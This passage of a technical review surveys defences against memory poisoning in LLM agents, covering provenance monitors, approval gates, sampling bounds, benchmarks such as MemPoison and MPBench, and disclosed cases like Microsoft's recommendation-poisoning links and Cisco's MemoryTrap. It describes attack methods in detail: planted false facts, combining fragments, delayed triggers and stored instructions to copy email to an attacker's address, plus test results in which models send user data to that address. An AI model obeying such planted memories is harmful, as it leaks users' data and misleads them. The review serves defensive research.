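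The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the monitor directly enforces the definition of safety. It mainly shows that the other operations cannot undermine the check.

### What the machine check covers

Louck used TLC, a program that examines every reachable state of a model, to check a system with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. None of the system's 3,270 reachable states broke the safety rule. In a second check, TLC started from every state that satisfies a slightly stronger rule, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks the stronger rule. Louck extended the result to any number of memories and sessions with a pen-and-paper argument.

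These checks assume that the labels are correct. Louck tested what happens when an attacker compromises trusted sources. No attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. When the two sources shared upstream data, 67% of attacks succeeded if the monitor only counted sources, and none succeeded if it checked whether they were independent. Requiring three confirmations stopped an attacker with two compromised sources.

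However, Louck's algorithm applies the two-source rule only to values that come from untrusted memory. A value from a trusted tool needs no second source if no untrusted memory supports it. One compromised tool could therefore supply a false account number, and the monitor would accept it.

The monitor must also trace a value to the memory it came from. Tracing is harder if an agent assembles an account number from fragments in several memories, and Louck leaves that problem to future work.

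In tests on eight models, attacks that hid their origin succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and in none of 576 attempts with the labels. The labels also stayed intact when Louck used mem0 as the store, because the monitor keeps them separate from the text that mem0 rewrites. Legitimate actions went ahead if two trusted sources confirmed the value; otherwise, the user had to approve them.

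### The warranty note under these rules

Suppose the writer model takes descaling advice from the manufacturer's official page and the five-year warranty claim from the forum post, and merges them into one note. Under Louck's rule the whole note becomes untrusted, so the official advice loses its authority. The firewall of Xu and colleagues would avoid this loss because it sets authority for each claim. Saving the two claims as separate notes would also avoid it.

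A customer with a three-year-old machine then asks for a free repair. If the assistant tries to order the repair, the monitor finds that the order depends on an untrusted warranty period. The product register and the legal department's terms both give two years, so neither confirms the figure. The monitor blocks the order unless the user approves it.

The operator has to decide who counts as the user. If the system treats the customer as the user, the customer can approve the repair. The customer could also type the false warranty period into the chat and have the monitor label it as trusted. In a support system, an employee should probably have the power to approve.

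If the customer only asks how long the warranty lasts, the assistant can still answer "five years". Louck's guarantee does not cover ordinary answers, and biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including the origin labels. Louck suggests showing the memory's source with the answer. An operator could instead treat any statement about a warranty as a consequential action, but the monitor would then have to find the relevant value in free text rather than read it from a field in a tool call, as it does in Louck's design.

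Even when labels are correct, a system's designers must also decide how to use them. *Utility Under Attack* found that ranking memories by correct labels either let poison through or pushed out honest outside evidence.

### Approval before the agent reads a memory

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the agent can read as well as what it can do. It trusts only what the user types and what someone has approved. It treats the output of every tool as untrusted, so text doesn't become trusted when a tool repeats it.

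1. A separate reader model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memories.
2. The main agent receives a handle, which is a reference that reveals nothing about the text it stands for.
3. When the agent wants to use the text, a gate displays the exact wording, its source and the user's original instruction.
4. If the user or a designated model approves, the system creates a trusted copy for use with the named tool. The original stays untrusted.

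Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. *Action integrity* means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that someone approved, word for word, for that tool. *Reasoning integrity* concerns two runs with the same typed input, timing and random choices but different untrusted memories. The agent behaves identically in both runs if the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions.

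The second property holds because the agent receives only trusted text, handles, decisions and a few fixed replies. Even an empty search returns the same kind of handle as a successful one. Hidden memories can therefore influence the agent only by changing what the gate displays or what the approver decides. Unlike Louck's, this protection extends to ordinary answers.

Both proofs assume correct source labels, unchangeable stored text and an accurate display. Action integrity also assumes that the approver intends the exact value for the named tool. Unlike Louck's approvals, these approvals are reusable and do not cover the rest of the transaction, so an account number that someone approved for one invoice could later receive a different payment.

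Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both properties for the core single-user system over runs of any length. Some extensions, including the handling of batches in a full run, have so far been proved only on paper. The Lean check does not show that a deployed system matches the model or that an approver makes good decisions.

For the warranty note, the official page and the forum post both start out untrusted. An approver who sees "Warranty: five years" with the forum as its source may reject it. If the approver accepts it, the assistant can repeat the false figure without violating either theorem. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system does not mean factual correctness.

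When language models acted as approvers, no attack in the main tests succeeded. But even with a gate that approved everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, so the tests were a weak check of the approvers' judgement. Models acting as approvers for their own agents wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests.

Jiang and colleagues also dispute how widely one of Louck's results applies. Louck's comparison included a stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that control how untrusted data can affect an agent. The stand-in did no better than no defence, and 84% of direct attacks and 68% of hidden ones succeeded. Jiang and colleagues argue that the tested configuration treated all retrieved memory as trusted, so its failure does not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. The objection is sound, because a version that kept its labels from one session to the next would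 have the information the stand-in lacked. Such a version would also satisfy Louck's requirement for write-time labels.

### Sharing approvals by vote

Approving every memory takes work, so Jiang and colleagues let users share their decisions. An item becomes "community-confirmed" for a tool after *N* endorsements. Each identity's endorsement of an exact text counts once, and the endorsers must come from several separate groups.

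A rejection freezes the item and starts a dispute. Users who later need the item and have not judged it before form a panel of up to *k* members. The item survives if *m* of them accept it, and a set number of rejections removes it.

Let *q* be the lowest probability that an honest reviewer detects the poison, *f* the number of identities the attacker ever controls, and *s* the number of those that can sit on panels. The probability that a poisoned item wins promotion in one attempt is at most

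(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − s of k − s honest panel members accept it)

The published example uses N = 10, k = 31, m = 20, f = 2, s = 1 and q = 0.6. The first term is 0.4⁸, or 0.07%. The second is the probability that at least 19 of 30 honest panel members miss the poison, which is 0.83%. Their sum is 0.896%, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts could expect at most about 0.9 promotions. Requiring more endorsements lowers only the first term.

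The result depends heavily on *q*. A reviewer may notice a strange instruction but have no reason to doubt a false warranty period. If reviewers detected the false period only 20% of the time, the formula would give more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. The value of *q* also has to hold for the most easily fooled honest group the attacker can reach, whatever decisions came earlier. The risk is higher when reviewers share a blind spot.

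The voting system needs further assumptions:

- An approved item must be valid for every user. A warranty period that applies in only one country would not qualify.
- The number of identities an attacker can ever control must have a known limit. If anyone can open unlimited accounts, there is no valid value for *f*.
- Enough eligible new reviewers must keep arriving to settle disputes. Otherwise the item stays frozen, which delays useful knowledge but does not promote poison.

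In a trial with communities of up to 90 agents, the filter promoted none of 12 planted injections, but it may also have removed useful knowledge. For all three models, agents in the largest communities scored higher on average with the unfiltered shared entries than with the promoted ones (0.882 versus 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). Jiang and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

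### A limit on false answers

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, gives a numerical bound on how often a few hostile memories can change an answer. The system works as follows:

1. A server signs each entry with a secret key when the agent saves it, and the system ignores unsigned entries.
2. For each question, the system retrieves the *m* most similar signed entries.
3. It draws *k* of them at random and has a model answer from those alone. It repeats this several times.
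4. A model judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

Signatures stop an attacker who writes directly to the database, but not an attack through the forum post, because the agent signs the note it makes from the post. The random samples are meant to limit the damage from these entries.

Suppose at most *t* of the *m* retrieved entries are hostile. The probability that one sample contains none of them is

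p = C(m − t, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *m*. With 20 retrieved entries, samples of five and one hostile entry, p is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The proof assumes the worst, that every sample with a hostile entry produces a malicious answer. A malicious majority then requires a hostile entry in at least three of five samples, which has probability

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

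The bound is therefore 10.4% for one hostile entry, 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three. In 450 trials with one hostile entry, Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0%. The method needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

The proof is based on strict majorities, but the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. Five answers could split into two malicious, two correct and one that is neither, and the algorithm has no rule for such a tie. If ties went to the malicious label, hostile entries in only two samples could be enough to produce a malicious answer, and the probability of at least two such samples is 36.7%. Requiring at least three malicious labels before returning a malicious answer would restore the published bound.

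The judge is another difficulty, because a deployed judge would often lack the known correct and false answers that came with each of Sharma's test questions. Without them, it might be unable to tell whether "two years" or "five years" is the malicious answer.

Sampling also tends to filter out true facts that few entries contain. If only one of 20 retrieved entries gives the correct warranty period, that entry has the same 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three samples. Sharma measured a smaller loss on ordinary questions, with correct answers falling from 90% to 85%, but the store held ten legitimate entries and each sample contained half of them.

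The limit on hostile entries is especially hard to guarantee in a store that a model writes into. Sharma's rule of thumb is to retrieve about 19 entries for each hostile one to keep the bound near 10%. EnrichIndex-style enrichment can turn one forum post into 22 texts. If all 22 repeated the false warranty period and were retrieved as separate entries, the system would have to retrieve about 418 entries to follow the rule. An operator could group the texts by original source and sample whole groups, so that one post counted as one hostile entry.

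## Benchmarks that compare defences on the same attacks

Researchers usually test a new defence on attacks they chose themselves, so a scanner that stops 80% of attacks in one paper may be weaker than one that stops 60% in another. A benchmark makes defences easier to compare by testing them against the same attacks, with the same models and scoring.

### Three levels of attack

*MemPoison* compares twelve defences on 1,227 cases. In each case, an agent starts with correct memories, takes in hostile text from a user's message, a tool's output or another agent's message, and later gets a task that the text was meant to influence. The researchers tested ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, and three memory formats. The first format stores each message whole, the second splits messages into single facts, and the third stores messages alongside notes and a summary. The system retrieves the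 three records that share the most words with each task.

The benchmark has three levels of attack, illustrated here with invented notes about the coffee machines. The corruption rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's response matches what the attacker wanted.

| Level | What enters the store | Example | Cases | Corruption with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One record that is harmful by itself | "The warranty on every machine is now five years." | 353 | 45.37% |
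| 2 | Harmless-looking fragments that combine | "Partner shops sell machines with extended cover." "Extended cover lasts five years." "Harbour Kitchens is a partner shop." | 253 | 51.73% |
| 3 | A record that matters only in a later context | "During the January sale, staff approve repairs without checking the purchase date." | 621 | 76.72% |

A check that reads one record at a time is unlikely to reject the level 2 fragments, because each could be true and none contradicts the manufacturer's standard terms, which still give two years. They cause harm only when a customer of Harbour Kitchens asks about a three-year-old machine and the assistant retrieves all three fragments. The level 3 record has no effect for most of the year, so an operator who tests the store in June will see correct answers.

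The benchmark's own examples contain more that a checker could detect. At level 2, the last fragment contains the address of the attacker's server, and the level 3 example is a standing instruction to copy a monthly report to an outside address. Blocking any one necessary fragment also stops a level 2 attack, so a checker that independently caught each of three fragments 20% of the time would stop about half of such attacks.

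The level 1 cases are probably harder to detect than typical single-record attacks, because human reviewers rejected 1,007 of the 2,575 candidate cases, mostly level 1 cases that were too explicit, too easy to detect or unrealistic.

### Results for twelve defences

Averaged over the ten models, corruption was 62.55% with no defence. The second column below gives the share of correct answers when nobody attacks.

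| Defence | Correct without attack | Corruption, all cases | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40% | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 93.98% | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Consistency check on writes | 93.71% | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Novelty filter on writes | 94.02% | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
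| The three above combined | 93.77% | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |
| Model judge (Qwen3-8B) | 93.81% | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| PromptGuard | 93.27% | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
| Erasing suspect passages, then rechecking | 93.12% | 27.67% | 10.78% | 30.49% | 36.12% |
| Voting over altered copies (SmoothLLM) | 93.20% | 28.13% | 9.24% | 31.35% | 37.55% |
| Memory sanitisation | 92.98% | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
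| Input moderation | 93.60% | 30.82% | 14.74% | 31.63% | 39.63% |
| Perplexity filter | 61.28% | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |
| Perplexity with novelty and drift | 93.15% | 30.47% | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated level 1 corruption but left more than a fifth of level 2 tasks and more than a quarter of level 3 tasks corrupted. The small model judge did better at level 3, cutting corruption from 76.72% to 19.23%, so many level 3 records must have contained something suspicious when they arrived, even though their effect came later.

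The consistency check uses no model. It compares a new record with each trusted memory and computes

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × conflicting details + 0.20 × update wording

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and the total cannot exceed 1. The conflicting details include web domains and email addresses, and update wording means words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects a record if its risk against any trusted memory exceeds 0.58.

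This formula works better against a false server address than against a false warranty period. If the check does not treat "five years" as a conflicting detail, a false note that gives this period without update wording scores at most 0.45 and will pass. A genuine notice that the manufacturer has updated the warranty to three years can score up to 0.65, so the check could reject the true note and admit the false one.

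The perplexity filter was the only defence that badly damaged ordinary answers, cutting accuracy from 94.40% to 61.28%. It removes text with high perplexity, which includes web addresses, code and configuration values, but the poison was often fluent. Level 1 corruption rose from 45.37% to 50.49%, perhaps because the filter removed correct records that would have contradicted the poison.

The high accuracy of the other defences is weaker evidence than it seems. In runs without an attack, the system wrote only the agent's starting memories, which the consistency and novelty filters let in unchecked, so the accuracy figures do not measure how often these filters would refuse a genuine update. For defences with an adjustable threshold, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of harmless memories in a separate sample. An operator with the same target would accept losing about 150 of every 1,000 harmless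 notes.

*MemPoison* reports a test with genuine updates for only one setup, a control that refuses every write. Corruption fell to 3.70%, but the agent answered just 2.20% of the questions that depended on an update. Since no poison entered the store, the 3.70% probably comes from chance matches and scoring errors. The combined defence's corruption rate of 3.94% at level 1 may therefore be close to the lowest this scoring can give.

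The scorer compares the words of each response with the correct and hostile targets. Two people labelled 800 responses to check the scorer's accuracy. It recognised all 193 responses that both people considered corrupted, but it also counted as corrupted 63 that they considered ambiguous, so the published corruption rates are probably somewhat too high.

These results also come mostly from small stores. With 500 older records in the memory systems Mem0 or MemGPT, corruption without a defence was between 39% and 44%. In Mem0 it fell to about 21% when the search used only vectors instead of both vectors and keywords.

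### Finding where a defence failed

A correct answer can mean that the defence blocked the poison, that the search missed it, or that the model ignored it. The researchers separate these cases with a counterfactual method:

1. They take a run in which the agent retrieved the poison, and score from 0 to 1 how closely the response matches the attacker's target.
2. They remove the poison from the retrieved records and repeat the task with everything else unchanged.
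3. They score the new response. The drop in the score measures the poison's influence.

At level 1, removing the poison halved the average score, from 0.532 to 0.266, and corrected 95.7% of the corrupted responses. It corrected 88.9% at level 2 and 92.2% at level 3. The correction rates were slightly higher when the researchers deleted the poison from the store and searched again.

For two fragments, the method also computes

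interaction = drop without the first + drop without the second − drop without both

Suppose the score is 0.9 with both fragments and 0.3 if either or both are missing. Removing the first fragment, the second, or both lowers the score by 0.6, so the interaction is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. If the fragments were two copies of one false statement, removing one copy would change nothing, and the interaction would be 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The measured average at level 2 was 0.176, which suggests that the attacks often needed both fragments. For level 3, the method repeats the test in an ordinary context, where the poison's influence was 0.242 lower than in the context that triggers it.

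The write-time defences failed at different points, and the figures here are averages across them. At level 1, the defences blocked 40.19% of the poison, and in 25.79% of cases it entered the store, came up in the search and influenced the response. At level 2, the poison entered the store in another 38.59% of cases, but the search did not return every fragment. When it returned them all, the poison influenced 83.6% of responses. At level 3, the poison got through and influenced 47.16% of responses. These figures count any drop in the score, so they include some responses that were still correct.

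Without a defence, level 2 corruption rose steeply as the researchers increased the number of records the search returned. Some of the protection at level 2 therefore comes from the search returning only three records. An operator who lets an agent retrieve more records to improve its answers may also let it retrieve the missing piece of an attack.

### Six kinds of attack on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench to compare the channels through which agents save memories. It has 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. They trace the attacks to nine weaknesses:

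- **In the model:** it confuses instructions with data, and loses track of where text came from.
- **In the prompts:** the rules on what to save are vague, and compaction does not separate trusted from untrusted text.
- **In the system:** nothing checks a write, all sources share one context, outsiders can trigger compaction by supplying long text, nothing checks a new skill, and later revisions reinforce a poisoned skill.

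The tests covered two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The attack success rate measures only how often the poison reached memory. A second rate measures the share of stored poison that influenced a later session. The product of the two, shown here as "overall", is the share of all attacks that did both.

| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, overall | HERMES, stored | HERMES, overall |
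|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.25% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree | 67.89% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.10% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the agent's saving rules | 8.33% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 26.0% |
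| Hostile step in a task that becomes a skill | – | – | 58.33% | 36.0% |

Both agents used the same model, so the large gap must come from their designs. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. An operator can therefore reduce the risk considerably by narrowing the rules on what an agent saves and loads, without adding a scanner. The agent may then forget useful information more often, which Dash and colleagues did not measure.

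They also tested four prompt-injection defences, first as published and then with three of them retrained or adapted for memory poisoning. Strong-signal attacks contain explicit commands or other recognisable patterns that weak-signal attacks lack.

| Defence | Recall | False positive rate | Recall, strong-signal | Recall, weak-signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
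| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

Retraining helped PIGuard detect weak-signal attacks but raised its false positive rate from 0.33% to 5.33%. The original CommandSans flagged 45% of harmless examples, possibly because some contained legitimate requests to save something, which it would treat as instructions and remove.

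PromptArmor caught 42.5% of weak-signal attacks while flagging only 1% of harmless text, although Dash and colleagues describe these attacks as indistinguishable from legitimate content. Their published examples include advice to re-enter a password on an unfamiliar website, which a capable model can recognise as suspicious. The false statements in Karunanidhi's test, such as a wrong number of playlists, contained no such clue, and the scanner refused none of the 360.

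These tests measured only what the defences flagged. The researchers did not run the agents with the defences switched on. In some cases they also labelled the hostile text as untrusted, which a real system might not do.

### Storing an instruction and acting on it

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) treats storing an instruction and obeying it as separate events. In the first of four sessions, the user asks an agent to find compliance rules in a document collection and save them. A planted memo contains an instruction to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The next two sessions are unrelated, and in the fourth the user asks the agent to draft a status email. Between sessions, the system erases the conversation but keeps the memory and the document collection.

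Leong tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most in ten runs each. Seven sent email to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, eleven did so less often, and eleven never did. Three of the models that never did had stored the attacker's address in most runs, so Leong tested them again with a user who supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email.

| Model | Attacker's address in memory | Sent to attacker, user asks for a draft | Sent to attacker, user asks to send |
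|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

These models had sent almost no email in the first test, so their scores of zero did not show that they would refuse the instruction. Other models protected the store. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, saved the address in only a few runs, always inside a security warning.

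The wording of the stored record also seems to matter. In the second test, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where the memory held a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 runs where it held a warning, a request to verify the rule or no record of the address. This is only an association, since the same model wrote the record and later acted on it. If laundering removes such warnings, it may make a stored attack more likely to work.

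Leong also ran six defences on nine open-weight models. On the seven models whose results Leong considers reproducible, the attack succeeded in 99.6% of runs with no defence and in every run with each of five defences. Two of these defences inspected only the user's question, which contained no poison. Two others scanned retrieved documents before the agent could save anything from them, and the fifth added security rules to the prompt.

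The two document scanners were in the right place but too weak to flag the memo. One was a classifier built from 60 examples and the other a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model also missed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it all 50 times, with no false alarms on 50 showings of harmless documents. That test used only one hostile memo and ten harmless documents, and Leong did not run these larger models as a defence inside the agent.

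The sixth defence removed the tool for recalling memories, and the attack failed in every run on those seven models. On three other models it still succeeded in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs, because they retrieved the memo again from the document collection. In a separate experiment on two OpenAI models, the attack succeeded in none of 905 runs once Leong removed access to both the memories and the document collection. An operator who deletes a poisoned memory should therefore also delete its source from every other store the agent can search.

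An earlier version of the paper reported much lower attack success rates for the hosted models because a bug made the memory tool save a label instead of the attacker's rule. GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. A zero attack success rate is therefore convincing only if the researchers also confirm that the memory works.

### What defences cost when nobody attacks

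*The Price of Safety* measures defences on ordinary conversations. Each set-up was run three times on five long conversations from the LoCoMo collection, with 750 turns and 255 questions in total. The same model wrote the memories, answered the questions and ran the two defences that need a model.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
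| Pattern filter on writes | +0.7 | 0% | None |
| Origin check on writes | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| Model screen on writes | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Model filter on retrieved memories | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories judged |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the test could have missed a small reduction. For the read-time filter, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. The write-time screen's gain of 4.7 points is probably not a real benefit, because blocking a turn changes the memories that the writer model extracts afterwards, which can raise or lower accuracy. In one conversation, the origin check appeared to add 9.1 points, although it could not have blocked anything because the system treated every turn as coming from the user.

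Accuracy also did not show how much information the read-time filter withheld. The filter dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An independent reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories, and the author settled four unclear cases. Only two of the 50 drops were justified. Another 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one, presumably because the remaining memories often contained enough to answer it.

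The conversations were everyday talk, which a filter is unlikely to flag. The same paper cites a test on AgentDojo in which false alarms from an injection detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, with no attack present. A company storing security reports or maintenance instructions should therefore measure the effect of false alarms on its own documents.

An earlier version reported that the read-time filter lowered the score by 4.4 points. But those filtered runs also used a different model to answer the questions, and this change alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4.

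### Checking at write time and at read time

In *The Price of Safety*, the write-time screen received whole turns, including the speaker's name, and blocked 0.4% of them. The read-time filter received only a short memory, without its source or the question, and dropped 2.2%. The prompts also differed, so timing alone may not explain the gap.

As with sanitising, the write-time work took fewer model calls than the read-time filter. It used 750 per run, one for each turn, while the filter used 2,550, ten for each question.

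Read-time defences have an advantage against attacks made of several fragments, because pushing one fragment out of the results can break the attack. In *MemPoison*, source weighting lowered the rank of memories from tools and other agents, and to a lesser degree those from users. This cut level 2 corruption from 51.73% to 17.04%, slightly better than the consistency check. It had almost no effect at level 1, where the harmful record needs only one of the three places in the results. The test favoured source weighting, because all the correct starting memories had the highest weight. Source weighting would do worse in a store that relies on honest outside evidence, as ranking by trust did in Karunanidhi's test.

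A read-time check could also compare the retrieved records with one another and with the question. For the Harbour Kitchens customer, it could detect that three recent notes from one source together override the manufacturer's terms. The read-time defences in these two studies did not make this comparison. Source weighting adjusts each record's rank by its channel, and the model filter evaluates each memory alone.

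Warnings added to a memory at read time did not help in Leong's tests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each sent the data in all 50 runs even when the system marked the recalled rule as unvalidated. A direct prohibition in the prompt stopped GPT-5.1 every time but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini. Removing unauthorised addresses from recalled text stopped the attack on three open-weight models, but Leong expects that an attacker would get past this defence by disguising the address.

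### Why the results differ

The studies use different definitions of a successful attack, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What counts as success for the attacker | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| *MemPoison* | The later response matches the hostile target | No |
| Dash and colleagues | The poison is in memory, with later influence scored separately | No |
| Leong | The agent sends an email to the attacker | No |
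| *The Price of Safety* | There are no attacks | – |

GPT-5.4 failed in all 40 of Leong's first runs by the storage measure but in none of them by the email measure. It then failed by the email measure in all 20 runs in which the user asked it to send the email. The choice of measure also affects how models rank. In *MemPoison*, GPT-5 had the highest corruption rate of the ten models (66.87%) and GPT-4o the lowest (54.67%). In Leong's first test, GPT-4o emailed the attacker in all ten runs and GPT-5 in only one. A model that often repeats a stored fact may still not send an email when the user asked only for a draft.

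Results for scanners differ partly because of the thresholds used. PromptGuard missed about three-quarters of the hidden instructions in Thienpreecha and Subramanian's PDFs, but it cut corruption by more than half in *MemPoison*, where it flagged any text that scored above about 0.25. A threshold that low catches more poison but also refuses more harmless notes.

The studies agree that defences catch explicit instructions more easily than plausible statements, and no single defence in these comparisons stopped every attack without serious drawbacks. Combining defences helped in *MemPoison*. In *The Price of Safety*, combined defences used as many extra tokens as the individual defences did in total.

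### Attackers who adapt

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) uses an adaptive attacker, an automated search that keeps generating new attacks without access to the target agent's internal workings. With no memory defence, attack success rates reached 85% to 100% against models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, and the poison still worked after 100 or more harmless sessions. The benchmark also covers four memory defences. They impaired ordinary use to widely varying degrees, and for some kinds of task the impairment was too severe to be practical.

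Leong compares these results with those for the fixed memo, which succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 6 of 10 runs, whereas the adaptive attack reached a success rate of 85%. The set-ups differ and ten runs are few, so adaptation may account for only part of the gap. Soft Instruction Control also did worse when Walter and colleagues let the attacker adapt. The combined defence in *MemPoison* has not been tested against an adaptive attacker, and two of its three parts reject records using fixed formulas with public weights and thresholds.

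## Reports from deployed systems, and official guidance

The attackers in these benchmarks were researchers, but Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) reported that ordinary companies have also tried to plant text in the memories of other people's assistants.

### Web links that plant recommendations

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source.

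Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole passages of advertising, including product features and selling points. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers promote them as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

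The figure of 50 counts prompts, and one prompt might appear in a single email or in a million, so the figure is a poor guide to how many memories changed. Microsoft does not report how many links it reviewed, how many people clicked, or how many assistants saved the text. It illustrates the attack with an invented website that ends up in an assistant's saved memories, but adds that success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft's Copilot now filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete memories. Several behaviours people had reported earlier could no longer be reproduced, though Microsoft gives no success rates from before or after the changes.

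These links would also be a problem for origin labels. The designs of Motwani, Louck, and Jiang and colleagues all trust what the user states or types. A pre-filled link puts a company's words in the user's input box, so a platform that labels text by channel could record them as the user's statement. To avoid this, the platform would have to label text from a link as coming from a separate, untrusted channel.

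Microsoft also warns that an assistant's trust in a website may extend to comments and forum posts on it. If the false five-year warranty appeared in a forum on the coffee-machine manufacturer's own website, an assistant with a saved memory that the site is authoritative might treat the post as reliable. Microsoft describes this as a risk and reports no measured case.

Microsoft published searches that administrators can use to find such links in emails, chat messages and records of clicks. The searches match words such as "remember", "trusted" and "future" in the pre-filled request, so they would also flag a harmless link that asks for a summary of an article on the future of solar power. If Microsoft used similar searches to find its own examples, that would explain why all of them contained such words. A match shows that a link arrived or that someone clicked it, but the administrator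 still has to check the assistant's saved memories to find out whether the link worked.

### Flaws that researchers disclosed

Cisco's researchers found a way to plant lasting instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and called it MemoryTrap. OWASP's May 2026 post, *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, describes the attack. It began when a developer downloaded a shared code project, asked the agent for help, and approved its suggestion to install missing software packages. Hostile content then reached the agent's long-term memory and the global configuration for its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically. The content also influenced the system prompt, which gave it much of the authority of the product's own instructions. The effects carried over to other projects and survived a restart of the computer.

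After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The post calls this the right fix for the route that Cisco found. The fix gives a poisoned memory less authority when the agent reads it, but the post mentions no new check on what the agent saves. Such a check might not have been enough, because if an installed package can change memory files directly, it bypasses a scanner that inspects only what the agent saves.

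Researchers had demonstrated similar flaws in other products. According to the security company Snyk, Johann Rehberger showed in early 2025 that a document could make Google Gemini save false facts for later sessions. Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* describes a demonstration by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team in which a web page planted instructions in the long-term memory of Amazon Bedrock Agents.

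A demonstration proves that an attack was possible on the version tested. It does not show whether anyone used the flaw against a real victim, or how often the attack succeeds, since researchers tend to publish the attempt that worked.

### An error in a public incident record

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents for which a language model writes the summaries. Its record of Microsoft's findings, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), attributes the attacks to "over 50 companies", but Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

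Nothing suggests that an attacker caused this. The monitor works from news articles, so the model may have confused the two figures, or an article may have confused them first. Only a comparison with Microsoft's report would expose the error in both cases.

The OECD's page marks the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. An assistant that saved only the sentence about 50 companies would lose both warnings and could later cite the OECD as the source.

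### What OWASP and AWS recommend

In December 2025, OWASP published its best-known guidance on agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), with help from more than 100 experts. One entry covers memory and context poisoning. A separate OWASP guide to threats against agents describes countermeasures in more detail. In one of its scenarios, which closely resembles the warranty case, an attacker plants a false refund policy in a memory that several customer-service agents share.

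Before a system saves a memory, OWASP recommends that it should:

- scan the candidate for anomalies;
- let only trusted sources create lasting memories, and record the source of every change;
- have other agents or an outside service validate any change that will persist across sessions;
- check new knowledge against trusted sources, which OWASP calls "probabilistic truth-checking".

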